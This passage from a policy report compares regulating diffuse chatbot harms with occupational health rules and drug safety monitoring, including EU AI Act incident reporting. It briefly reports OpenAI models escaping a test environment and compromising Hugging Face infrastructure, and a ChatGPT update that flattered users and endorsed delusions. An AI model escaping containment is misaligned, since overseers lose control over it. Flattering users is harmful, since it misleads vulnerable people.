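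The comparison with chemicals can also mislead. Early suspicions proved right for Bogen's main examples, such as asbestos and the "forever chemicals" known as PFAS. But in 2000 the US government took saccharin, one of the sweeteners in the rat studies, off its list of suspected carcinogens, after researchers concluded that the way it caused tumours in rats does not apply to people. Bogen herself points out that AI models keep changing, unlike chemicals, and that limits on AI raise free speech problems that limits on industrial chemicals do not.

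### Repetitive strain

Repetitive strain injury is the closest precedent in occupational health because it comes from using an ordinary tool as intended. No single keystroke causes the injury, and the same work may injure one typist but not another. The main symptom is often pain, which a doctor cannot measure directly.

Even for repetitive strain injury, the amount of keyboard use was a poor guide to who reported symptoms. Thousands of Australian workers reported the injury in the early 1980s, and reports then fell even though keyboards had changed little. At Telecom Australia, telephonists reported it far more often than telegraphists, who typed much faster. Stress, furniture, publicity and access to compensation may all have contributed. If reports of harm from chatbots suddenly rise, regulators will have to consider similar explanations.

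OSHA issued a general ergonomics rule in November 2000. Most of an employer's duties under the rule began only after a worker reported an injury or lasting symptoms and if the job met a screening test, such as steady use of a keyboard or mouse for more than four hours a day. The employer then had to analyse the job, reduce the hazard and protect most of the worker's pay during recovery. OSHA estimated that the rule would cost $4.5 billion a year and bring about twice that in benefits, while business groups estimated far higher costs.

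In January 2001, a National Academies panel concluded that physical demands at work contribute to musculoskeletal injuries. Congress still repealed OSHA's ergonomics rule, which was meant to prevent those injuries, two months later. It used the Congressional Review Act, which also stops an agency from reissuing a rule in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law authorizing it. An expensive AI rule may likewise be repealed despite good evidence that AI causes harm.

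The EU took a different approach in its 1990 directive on screen work, which requires employers to act before anyone reports an injury. It protects people who habitually use a screen for a significant part of their normal work. Employers must assess workstations for risks to eyesight, physical problems and mental stress. They must also break up screen work with pauses or other tasks, though the directive sets no maximum number of hours. Workers are entitled to eye tests before they start and at regular intervals. The directive also covers software, which must suit the task and must not be used to monitor workers without their knowledge.

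Researchers cannot easily tell whether the directive prevented injuries. Member states had to apply it by the end of 1992, just as computers were spreading through offices, so there is no obvious comparison group. About three in five EU workers still reported muscle or joint complaints in the 2010s, but that figure includes nurses and builders, and it might have been higher without the directive. Trials of particular measures give only modest support. A 2018 Cochrane review of studies of office workers found inconsistent evidence for arm supports and alternative mice, and very weak evidence that extra breaks reduce discomfort.

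The directive has probably brought many people eye tests and better desks. It has also lasted more than three decades, unlike the American rule, perhaps partly because it requires less of employers. But lawmakers who copy it for AI should not assume that a duty to assess work and provide breaks will prevent much harm.

### What would a dose of AI be?

The most developed proposal comes from Šucha (2026), in *The silent accumulation*, a theoretical paper that presents no new data. It treats low-risk AI systems as possible contaminants of people's mental environment and would measure exposure in five parts:

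- **Frequency:** how often a person uses AI.
- **Duration:** how long each session lasts, and total exposure over a lifetime.
- **Intensity:** how strongly a system shapes thinking, for instance by personalising what it shows or trying to hold attention.
- **Number of systems:** how many kinds of AI a person uses at the same time.
- **Age:** the stage of life at which exposure happens, since developing minds may be more vulnerable.

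Šucha also distinguishes ways in which exposures might combine. They may add up, as in the noise formula, have no effect until the combined exposure passes a threshold, or amplify each other, as asbestos and smoking do. In a study of American insulation workers, asbestos alone multiplied the death rate from lung cancer by about 5 and smoking alone by about 11, while men with both exposures had more than 50 times the normal rate.

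Šucha's five parts are a useful list of things to record. Counting the systems a person uses matters because each company sees only its own part of that use. But the five parts can't yet be combined into a dose. The noise formula can combine a loud hour with a quieter one because regulators, drawing on research, set the hours allowed at each level. Šucha offers no such conversion, so there is no way to work out how many extra minutes of use are equivalent to using a second chatbot.

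The measure could also rank people wrongly. A programmer who works with four AI tools all day would score higher than Hailey on frequency, duration and number of systems, yet Sharma and colleagues found potential for harm much less often in conversations about software than in those about relationships. The measure leaves out what a person uses AI for, which Zaboski and colleagues consider more important than hours. Using a second assistant might also help a person if it disagreed with the first.

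Šucha concedes that much of the evidence is correlational, and proposes to begin with up to three years of monitoring in pilot groups. If exposure did not predict differences between people after researchers accounted for their backgrounds, the case for intensive regulation would weaken. This is a fair test, but a positive result would be less conclusive because the differences could have caused the exposure.

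Minutes of use are a simpler measure that companies can easily log, but they don't capture differences in purpose, like those in Hailey's case, or differences between media. *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction*, a paper on early childhood, points out that researchers designed time-based measures for media that mostly do not respond, such as a cartoon, and not for a character that adapts to what a child says.

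Time limits are uncertain even for older media. *Associations Between Early Screen Exposure and Neurocognitive Outcomes in Children* reviewed studies of children aged 2 to 5, which often found worse results starting at about two hours of screen time a day. According to the review, two hours should not be treated as a universal cutoff, because some studies counted all screen time and others counted only television or mobile devices.

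A useful measure of dose would probably differ for each harm. For loss of skill, it might be the share of a task that someone hands to AI. For anxious reassurance-seeking, it might be how often a person returns with the same worry. Counting minutes of use would capture neither, and researchers would still have to find out whether either predicts harm.

### What employers could do now

An employer can test for an effect without a unit of dose. Before installing AI software, a hospital could record how well each doctor finds growths without it, and repeat the check every year. This could detect the loss of skill that the Polish colonoscopy study suggests. Airlines already do something similar with pilots, who rely heavily on autopilot but must regularly show in a simulator that they can handle the aircraft themselves.

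Such tests have practical problems. A doctor who finds growths in 28 of 100 patients one year and 22 of 100 the next may just have seen different patients, because chance alone would produce a fall that large about one time in six. A hospital would need to pool results from many doctors or give them all the same recorded examinations. It would also need to start testing before everyone uses the software, because after that it would have no baseline, and people who trained with the software may never have had the unaided skill.

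Some existing employer duties could support this kind of check. The EU's 1989 framework directive makes employers responsible for workers' health and safety in every aspect related to work. They must assess risks, tackle them at source and consult workers about the health and safety consequences of new technology. An employer that brings in an AI assistant might have to consider whether it makes the work more stressful or isolating. The directive is harder to apply to lost skill, because losing the ability to judge claims alone doesn't make a claims handler ill.

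American law is narrower. Without a specific rule, OSHA can act only against recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The provision on functional capacity that supported the noise rule concerns toxic materials and harmful physical agents, and a chatbot is neither. *AI and the New Frontier of Cognitive Safety* (2026), an article in the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety that discusses Canada's system, argues that workplace safety must now cover "cognitive surrender", the gradual erosion of human judgment. Covering it in the US would probably take new legislation.

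The law may offer more protection where one person's lost skill endangers someone else. In Britain, employers must protect both their staff and the public from health and safety risks created by their work, as far as is reasonably practicable. A hospital that let its doctors' unaided skills decline and had no plan for software failures could have trouble showing that it had met this duty.

These duties would have done little to protect Hailey. Her employer might have had to assess her use of ChatGPT for customer emails, but it had no responsibility for her questions about her ex-boyfriend, and few people would want an employer to read them. Much of the use that worries psychiatrists happens outside work, where nobody has an employer's power to redesign the task or arrange a yearly test.

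## How does drug safety monitoring find harms that trials missed?

Drug regulators collect reports of suspected harm after a medicine goes on sale, look for patterns in them, and order or run studies to find out whether the medicine caused the harm. This work, called pharmacovigilance, does not depend on an employer, which matters because people take most medicines at home, much as they use chatbots. Reports are good at exposing rare and striking harms, such as liver failure in a healthy young adult, but regulators need large trials or health records to detect a small rise in a common condition, such as heart attacks or depression.

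### Why trials miss harms

Companies usually test a medicine on a few thousand people at most before approval. BMJ's *Rare adverse events in clinical trials* (2017) explains that most trials are large enough to detect a benefit but not a rare harm. If a medicine causes liver failure in 1 in 1,000 people, a trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of including even one case, because the chance that none of them develops it is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%.

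The rule of three applies the same arithmetic in reverse. If none of n patients has suffered a harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. Finding no cases among 3,000 people is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 1,000. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications in groups of more than 30 patients. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) explain that a doctor who sees no cases in one group of patients could quite possibly see three in the next group of the same size.

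If a chatbot trial as large as Kirk and colleagues' (2,028 people) had no cases of psychosis, the true rate could still be about 1 in 676. A service with 20 million similar users might then have nearly 30,000 cases.

One case of liver failure in a trial proves little, because people also get liver failure for other reasons. INHN's *Potential sampling error in an RCT*, a commentary published by a network for the history of psychiatric drugs, warns that researchers can easily fail to prove that a drug caused an event unless their trial has at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power.

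Trials test long-term use the least. ICH E1, an international guideline from 1994, covers medicines for long-term use in conditions that do not threaten life. It recommends that about 1,500 people take such a medicine before approval, but only 300 to 600 of them for six months and 100 for a year. If none of those 100 people experiences a particular harm, the rule of three implies that it could still affect up to about 3% of patients within a year. Trials also tend to leave out pregnant women, frail old people and patients with several illnesses, many of whom will take the medicine later.

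### Thalidomide

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and many women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe malformations, especially missing or shortened limbs, in an estimated 10,000 or more children. In December 1961 the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* that almost 20% of the babies he had seen whose mothers took the drug had multiple severe abnormalities, while about 1.5% of babies normally had an abnormality. The German paediatrician Widukind Lenz had independently come to suspect the drug, and its manufacturer had withdrawn it in Germany a few weeks before McBride's letter appeared.

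The limb defects were so unusual that a doctor who saw several could tell something was wrong. But most doctors saw no more than one, and had nowhere to report it. Britain therefore set up a national reporting system, the Yellow Card scheme, in 1964, and the World Health Organization began pooling reports from ten countries in 1968.

### What counts as an adverse reaction

*Title I Definitions*, the opening part of the EU's medicines directive, defines an adverse reaction as "a response to a medicinal product which is noxious and unintended". This includes harm from a medicine that isn't faulty, such as a fatal bleed caused by a blood thinner that worked as designed. By contrast, someone who sues under product liability law generally has to show a defect.

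The EU's definition of an adverse drug reaction once covered only reactions at normal doses, but a 2010 directive extended it to reactions from medication errors, misuse and abuse. Under the directive, a reaction counts as suspected if there is a reasonable possibility that the medicine caused it. Abuse means intentional excessive use with harmful physical or psychological effects, and the Council of the European Union kept that definition in its February 2026 text for a new directive. Similar rules for AI could cover harm from a chatbot that behaved as its maker intended, such as one whose agreeableness made an anxious user worse, and harm to a user who talked to it for ten hours a day.

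Companies must report serious reactions to EU regulators within 15 days and other reactions within 90. A reaction is serious if it kills or endangers the patient, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting or significant disability, or is a birth defect. If a chatbot were a medicine, the case of Østergaard's patient, who spent time on a psychiatric ward, would count as serious, but Hailey's probably would not.

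The EU is about to replace the directive. The European Parliament approved the new rules on 25 November (Euronews, *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?*, 2026), and they enter into force on 23 December (RAPS, *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month*, 2026). A transition will last until 2028 (European Medicines Agency, *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*).

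### From report to signal

Suppose a woman who recently started a new migraine medicine sees her doctor because her skin has turned yellow. The doctor suspects the medicine and files a report. Regulators call this a spontaneous report because nobody asked the doctor to look for the problem. The report needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. Staff then translate "yellow skin" into a standard term from a medical dictionary called MedDRA, so that a computer can count the case with others that doctors described differently.

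The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took in more than two million reports in 2025, up from 781,619 in 2011, according to Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*. Nobody could spot patterns by reading them all, so regulators use disproportionality analysis, which checks whether an effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports on one medicine. The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

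PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports on the medicine that mention the effect, and b is the number that do not. The letters c and d stand for the same two counts for all other medicines. In a hypothetical database, the figures for the migraine medicine might look like this:

| | Mention liver injury | Do not mention it | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migraine medicine | 20 | 180 | 200 |
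| All other medicines | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Liver injury appears in 10% of reports on the migraine medicine and 1% of reports on everything else, so the ratio is 10. In 2001 Evans, Waller and Davis proposed that British regulators look into any pair of medicine and effect with at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared of at least 4, a statistical test result that chance would seldom produce. They tried these criteria on 15 new medicines and got 481 signals. About 70% were reactions doctors already knew about, 13% probably came from the illness under treatment, and 17% needed further investigation.

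The ratio is calculated from reports alone, without the number of people who took the medicine, so a ratio of 10 does not mean that the migraine medicine makes liver injury ten times as likely. The 20 reports would amount to 1 in 100,000 users if 2 million people took it and 1 in 100 if 2,000 did, but the ratio would be 10 in both cases. Proposed registers of AI harms would have the same problem if they collected only reports.

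The ratio can also change when the danger stays the same. If a television programme prompted 200 more patients to report that the medicine made them feel sick, liver injury would account for 20 of 400 reports instead of 20 of 200, and the ratio would halve to 5. A medicine that doubled the risk of every illness could have a ratio of 1 for all of them, since no single effect would stand out.

Besides news coverage, reporting is influenced by the severity of the reaction, the kind of person reporting and how long the medicine has been on sale, according to *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, a German study of 20,854 reports. The study compared reports with prescriptions to get an idea of how many children had taken each medicine. The prescription data covered the roughly 90% of Germans with statutory health insurance, but left out hospital treatment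 and medicines bought without a prescription. Changes in the law also affect reporting. EU reports increased after new rules took effect in 2012, and according to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, the increase seems to come mainly from patients and other non-professionals reporting less serious reactions.

### Assessing individual cases

Once a signal appears, assessors look at the reports behind it. Many use the Naranjo scale, a list of ten questions with points for each answer. The questions include whether the reaction began after the patient took the medicine, whether something else could explain it, and whether it got worse at a higher dose. Assessors class the medicine as a definite cause if the total is 9 or more, a probable cause if it is 5 to 8, and a possible cause if it is 1 to 4.

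The best evidence in a single case often comes from stopping the medicine and starting it again. If a rash clears up when the patient stops, returns when she restarts and clears up when she stops again, coincidence is unlikely. This test works only for harms that come and go fairly quickly, so it can't be used for a heart attack or a birth defect, and no doctor should restart a medicine that may have destroyed someone's liver. It is also unreliable when the patient's condition affects the decision to stop. Hailey went days without ChatGPT at calmer times, so feeling better on those days would not show that the chatbot had made her worse.

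Many reports contain too little information to judge whether a drug caused the reaction. Heckmann and colleagues had four assessors score 723 FDA reports on the Naranjo causality scale. In 99% of them, the assessors could not score whether the reaction had followed the treatment, because the treatment dates were missing. None of the reports had enough information to determine whether changing the dose had changed the reaction. The FDA's own reviewers can do somewhat better because they can read doctors' written accounts as well as the database fields that the study used. Automation does not solve the problem. GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, often inferred from context that the timing was plausible when the experts had left the question open.

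### From signal to action

The next step is a controlled study. For the migraine medicine, researchers might use insurance records to compare 100,000 people who started it with 100,000 similar people who started an older one. If 30 people in the first group and 10 in the second developed liver injury, the new medicine would triple the risk compared with the older one and cause about one extra case for every 5,000 users.

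The regulator then weighs that risk against the benefit. It might add a warning to the label, require regular blood tests, limit the medicine to patients whom nothing else has helped, or withdraw it. If the suspected harm is severe and other treatments exist, it may act before the study is finished.

Rare reactions almost always come to light after approval, according to another INHN commentary, and the process starts with someone's report. The commentary also warns that the side effects listed on labels can include events the medicine did not cause. An effect's absence from the label is weak evidence that the medicine doesn't cause it, because a rare reaction may not have turned up yet.

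### How many reactions go unreported?

Most adverse drug reactions are never reported to a regulator. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% went unreported. To estimate underreporting, researchers need a second source of data, collected by actively looking for reactions. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) used this method at a Mexican drug company, comparing spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with reactions per 10,000 daily doses in a study that followed patients.

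Even severe reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Only 4% were reported to the national monitoring programme. By contrast, staff at one Australian centre reported cases for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to medicines. Because reporting rates vary this much, a regulator cannot estimate the true number of reactions by multiplying its count by a fixed factor.

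A few reports can be enough to reveal a rare and striking reaction, and even 4% of 674 cases is about 27 reports. Mild harms are more likely to go unreported. *Post-marketing safety concerns with pirfenidone and nintedanib*, a study of two lung medicines, notes that selective reporting can lead regulators to underestimate mild or short-lived effects. A patient who has become slightly less confident may not think of it as a side effect.

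### Small rises in common conditions

Suppose 10% of a group normally become depressed over a year, and a product raises that to 11%. Hardly any doctor would suspect the product, because ten of every eleven depressed users would have become depressed without it. A trial could detect the difference, but it would have to be very large. With 80% power and the usual 5% limit on false alarms, the number of people needed in each group is:

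n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.11 × 0.89) / (0.11 − 0.10)² ≈ 14,700

The figure 1.96 corresponds to the 5% limit and 0.84 to the 80% power. The trial would need about 29,400 people in total, more than 14 times as many as Kirk and colleagues' daily trial. Yet a rise of one percentage point among 20 million users would mean 200,000 extra cases of depression. Liver failure in 1 in 1,000 of those users would mean only 20,000 cases, but doctors would be far more likely to notice it.

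The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, caused a less noticeable kind of harm. The FDA approved it in 1999 for arthritis and other pain, and its main attraction was that it was easier on the stomach than older drugs. Many users were at an age when heart attacks are common anyway, so a doctor treating a heart attack had little reason to blame a painkiller.

The first strong evidence came from VIGOR, a trial Merck ran to test rofecoxib's effect on the stomach. It assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to rofecoxib or to naproxen, an older painkiller. Over about nine months, 20 people on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. The journal article published in 2000 left out three of the 20 rofecoxib cases. Merck argued that naproxen had protected people's hearts, and the trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group.

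A second trial, APPROVe, did include a placebo group. It tested whether rofecoxib could prevent bowel growths in 2,586 people. Among those taking the drug, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event (1.50 per 100 people per year), compared with 26 in the placebo group (0.78). Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after more than five years on sale. The first report of the trial stated that the risk increased only after 18 months of use, but the journal later corrected this because the statistics did not support it.

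The BMJ article recommends pooling trials because together they may reveal a harm that none shows clearly alone. Jüni and colleagues pooled rofecoxib trials in 2004 and found that by the end of 2000, trials with 20,742 patients and 52 heart attacks already pointed to about double the risk of heart attack. Merck and the FDA could have acted earlier. The FDA had no power at the time to order new wording on a label, and the label did not mention the VIGOR heart results until April 2002.

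David Graham, an FDA scientist, later led a study of 1.4 million patients of a Californian health care organisation. His team estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US. The estimate is rough because the team applied relative risks to national prescribing, but even the lower end is far larger than the toll of thalidomide, whose harm was much easier to recognise.

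### Looking for harm actively

In 2007 Congress required the FDA to build a system that searches health records instead of waiting for reports. The system, called Sentinel, uses records from insurers and health care organisations that cover well over 100 million people. These organisations keep their own data. The FDA sends them a program that counts, for example, how many people started a medicine and how many of them later went to hospital with a bleed, and they return mostly summary results. The FDA can then work out how common a harm is among people who took the medicine and compare that with the rate in another group, without storing everyone's medical records centrally.

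The blood thinner dabigatran was an early test. After approving it in 2010, the FDA received far more reports of serious bleeding for dabigatran than for warfarin, which doctors had used for more than 50 years. They knew that warfarin causes bleeding and had little reason to report it. But among new users, Sentinel's pilot version found 1.6 cases of stomach or bowel bleeding per 100,000 days of treatment with dabigatran and 3.5 with warfarin.

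That comparison did not fully adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. In 2014 the FDA published a more careful study of 134,000 older patients in Medicare, the public insurance scheme. Patients on dabigatran had more stomach and bowel bleeding than those on warfarin, but less bleeding in the brain and fewer deaths. The pilot had rightly corrected the impression that dabigatran was much more dangerous overall, but its result for stomach and bowel bleeding was wrong. Sentinel also depends on people seeing a doctor who records a diagnosis, so it would be a poor way to find loneliness or a gradual loss of skill.

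If the FDA cannot answer a safety question using reports and Sentinel, the 2007 law lets it order the company to study the question after approval. The FDA can require a clinical trial only if a study of ordinary patients would not be enough. Companies often take years to complete these studies. Woloshin and colleagues followed 614 studies that the FDA had required or that companies had promised in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, companies had completed just over half and had not started about a fifth.

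In Europe, companies must write a risk management plan before they sell a new medicine. The plan lists known and suspected risks and important gaps in knowledge, such as effects in pregnancy or after years of use, and sets out how the company will investigate them. Some medicines also carry a black symbol to show that they are under additional monitoring. According to the European Parliament, these include medicines with new active substances and some whose makers must carry out a safety study.

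Once a medicine is on sale, its maker normally has to submit a report reassessing its benefits and risks every six months for two years, then yearly for two years, and every three years after that. Each report must include sales figures and an estimate of how many people have taken the medicine. Regulators can therefore compare the number of reported reactions with the number of users, although many reactions go unreported.

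## Would post-market surveillance work for AI?

Post-market surveillance could probably find severe and recognisable harms from AI, such as psychosis linked to chatbots. Users, families and clinicians would need somewhere to report them, and companies would have to disclose how many people used each version. Mild harms, such as a loss of confidence, would need regular surveys because few people would report them. The EU already requires some monitoring after sale, but only for high-risk systems, and companies must report harm only if something went wrong with the system.

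### What the AI Act requires

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how each system performs throughout its lifetime, and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. These include managing foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a provider that had listed overreliance as a risk would have to look for it even if nobody had complained.

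Under the EU's AI Act, the results of post-market monitoring mostly stay in the provider's own files. The EU's medical device rules require manufacturers to tell regulators about a significant rise in minor incidents or expected side effects. The AI Act has no equivalent requirement, although a slow rise in minor problems may be the first visible sign of a diffuse harm.

The Act originally required the Commission to write a binding template for providers' monitoring plans by February 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept the requirement for a plan but replaced the binding template with guidance, including a model template, due by 2 September 2027. This gives providers more freedom, but regulators may find it harder to combine their results. For example, one maker of recruitment software might count complaints while another compares how often men and women pass its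 screening.

Under the European Union's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it finds that its system caused or probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and correct the problem. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025).

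The start date of these duties is not entirely clear. The omnibus law postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but did not change the 2 August 2026 start date for Articles 72 and 73. However, Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the postponed dates, in December 2027 and August 2028, for incident reporting too. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology law, lists both duties as already applying to AI in some regulated products. The bank's reading seems more workable, because a provider can hardly report on a high-risk system before the rules that define one apply.

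### When nothing has malfunctioned

The Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets the link to harm broadly. A provider must report an incident if the harm would probably not have happened without the AI system, even if a person acted in between. If software misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, the provider has to report it. Serious harm includes a hospital stay, or a psychological illness that stops someone from functioning day to day. Østergaard's patient, who developed delusions while using ChatGPT, would meet the test for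 serious harm.

The words "incident or malfunctioning" are the main obstacle. The Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or to perform as well as the provider promised in its technical documentation. Its examples are misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour.

Suppose a school uses software to mark pupils' work and choose their next exercise. This probably counts as a high-risk use. The software marks accurately and offers a hint whenever a pupil hesitates, as its provider intended. After two years, many pupils cannot solve a problem without hints. The provider has nothing to report, because the software worked as designed and the pupils' loss is not serious harm to health. The rule does not cover an everyday assistant at all, because it is not high-risk. Adding assistants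 to the high-risk list would not solve this, because an assistant that agrees too readily with users may also be working as designed.

A regulator could argue that endorsing a user's delusions is "unexpected" behaviour. This argument would be most convincing after a sudden change, such as the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, which OpenAI withdrew within days. It would be harder to make about an assistant that had been equally flattering since its launch. The reference to technical documentation also gives providers a reason not to promise any limit on flattery, because they can't be faulted for missing a limit they never set.

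The Commission quotes two broader definitions of "incident" in its footnotes. The EU's medical device regulation counts "any undesirable side-effect" as an incident. The OECD's definition includes a series of events in which the use of an AI system leads to harm, which would cover harm that builds up over many conversations. The Act does not define the word "incident", so the Commission could adopt a broader meaning in its final guidance, although the courts would ultimately decide what the word means.

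That guidance was due by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September, with some examples missing, and took comments until 7 November. Latvijas Banka still listed it as a draft in August 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, which does cover the models behind popular assistants. So far it has drawn attention mainly for security failures. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) warns that companies may not have to report future incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission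 asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and what they had changed in response. Since it is uncertain whether the duty covers future break-ins, it is unlikely to cover gradual harms such as a user's loss of confidence.

### A test against real incidents

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (May 2026), Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz looked for evidence that monitoring and reporting rules are followed when AI systems fail. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and removed older cases, scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and copyright disputes, which left 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. They then used software to search the reports for signs of compliance with nine provisions from the AI Act, the GDPR and a voluntary US framework. For example, they treated words such as "recall" or "shutdown"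 as a sign that a company had withdrawn its system.

The paper found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires in 77.1% of the 480 incidents. It found no sign of a report in 82.9% of the incidents to which Article 73 seemed relevant. Companies recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of cases, but usually after the harm had occurred. Internal monitoring uncovered only 24 of the incidents. Of these, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the rest.

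Mumtaz and colleagues consider that last contrast their most important finding, but it is partly circular. They judged compliance with Article 72 partly by how each incident was detected, so an incident that internal monitoring caught was likely to count as evidence of monitoring. The 77.1% is not a rate of lawbreaking, because the incidents happened before the duties applied, many of the systems may not be high-risk, and journalists have little reason to mention a company's monitoring plan. The researchers acknowledge that problems companies find and fix privately rarely reach the database.

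The study is therefore better evidence about public records than about companies' conduct. It found that journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases revealed 95% of these incidents, which is a good reason to let outsiders report harm. But the database lists incidents, so Hailey's two years of asking for reassurance would probably never have appeared in it.

### A public register

*Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa, 2026) proposes a public register where health professionals, users and relatives could report harm from chatbots, as they can for medicines. It also calls for regulators to treat widely used chatbots as high-risk and require scientific evaluation before release.

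A register would be cheap compared with a large trial, and it could pool cases that individual doctors see only once. If many people reported delusions soon after the same update, a regulator would know to investigate that update. The regulator could also use drug regulators' test for effects that make up an unusually large share of a product's reports. That test compares products with one another, though, so it would miss a harm that all chatbots cause equally.

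The number of reports could also mislead. Roughly 25 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year, so about 5,000 of a chatbot's 20 million users would develop one annually even if the chatbot were harmless. Many of them would have used it shortly before they fell ill, and some relatives would blame it. A thousand reports would justify an investigation, but that many could occur even if the chatbot had caused no harm.

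### Linked government data

In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue that governments should connect information on where companies have built AI into products, how people use those products, and what harm or benefit follows. Governments could ask for the number of users, the volume of use by industry and region, and what people use AI for. Britain's statistics office can already compel businesses to answer surveys, and that power might serve as a model.

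These figures would supply the denominator that a register lacks. They would be less useful for establishing cause. A region with heavy chatbot use might also have more depression because it has more students or fewer therapists. Researchers would need to know whether the heavy users were the ones who became depressed.

Stein and colleagues acknowledge several obstacles. Users expect privacy, usage figures can reveal business opportunities to competitors, and industry-funded monitoring can be poor. They also note that incident reporting in health care works best when it leads to standard corrective action. An incident register would therefore achieve little if nobody had the staff or authority to follow up on the reports.

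The EU has since created part of what post-market surveillance would need. Under the omnibus law, the AI Office supervises most assistants whose provider also built the underlying model. It can demand access to a system, appoint outside experts and order a company to keep data. But it can use these powers only to enforce the Act, which requires very little of an everyday assistant. That could change. According to Uuk, the Act's Advisory Forum discussed AI companions as a possible subject for its work in November 2026.

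### The Watchtower proposal

Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that companies test AI as though every user were a healthy adult. They propose three tiers of testing by organisations independent of the developer. In the first, simulated users continuously probe the system. One might represent an older man who manages his own savings and trusts whatever a fluent assistant tells him. In the second, specialists such as child psychologists and experts on ageing investigate the failures this reveals. In the third, the organisations monitor real use and compare each age group with its own baseline.

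Separate baselines for different groups of users could reveal changes that an overall average hides. Suppose teenagers make up 5% of an app's users and everyone spends 30 minutes a day on it. If the teenagers' time doubles, the overall average rises only to 31.5 minutes, which a company could easily overlook.

Baselines reveal only change, however, so they would miss dependence that an app has encouraged since its launch. Williams and Scurrell also concede that their measures of vulnerability have not been validated, and that differences between age groups may reflect when people grew up rather than their age. Their rules for deciding what deserves action are unclear too. They would let one grave case involving a vulnerable user outweigh many minor ones, but they also want regulators to add up mild signals, which matters more for diffuse harm. They do not explain how to combine the two approaches.

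### Where the FDA's remit ends

In the US, the FDA already monitors medical devices after sale and could do the same for a chatbot that treats depression. A manufacturer must report information suggesting that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, even if the device did not malfunction. This rule would suit slow harm better than Article 73 of the EU AI Act. In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee how to assess generative AI devices for mental health, including how to monitor them after sale. The FDA had not yet authorised any.

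In the US, as in the UK, whether software counts as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it for. So an assistant sold for everyday questions can remain outside the FDA's rules even if millions of people discuss their depression with it.

The FDA's requirements give companies a reason to avoid medical claims. The maker of the therapy chatbot Woebot closed its app in June 2025, and its founder largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting those requirements. General assistants could still discuss mental health problems without meeting them. Monitoring is also limited among the products the FDA does cover. Williams and Scurrell cite a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the agency have a plan for surveillance after release.

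### Does the drug analogy hold?

Drug monitoring relies on five things that are only partly available for a general AI assistant. For each one, the table compares drugs with assistants and gives the best available substitute.

| What monitoring needs | Prescribed medicine | General assistant | Best substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable product | Same active ingredient for years | Changes with updates and adapts to the user | Version logs and staggered releases |
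| Known user | Name, age and diagnosis on record | Often only an account | Panels of volunteers |
| Recorded dose | Strength and quantity supplied | Time and messages, separately at each company | Usage records sorted by purpose |
| Defined outcome | Standard medical terms | Standard terms only for diagnosable illness | Health records, questionnaires and skill tests |
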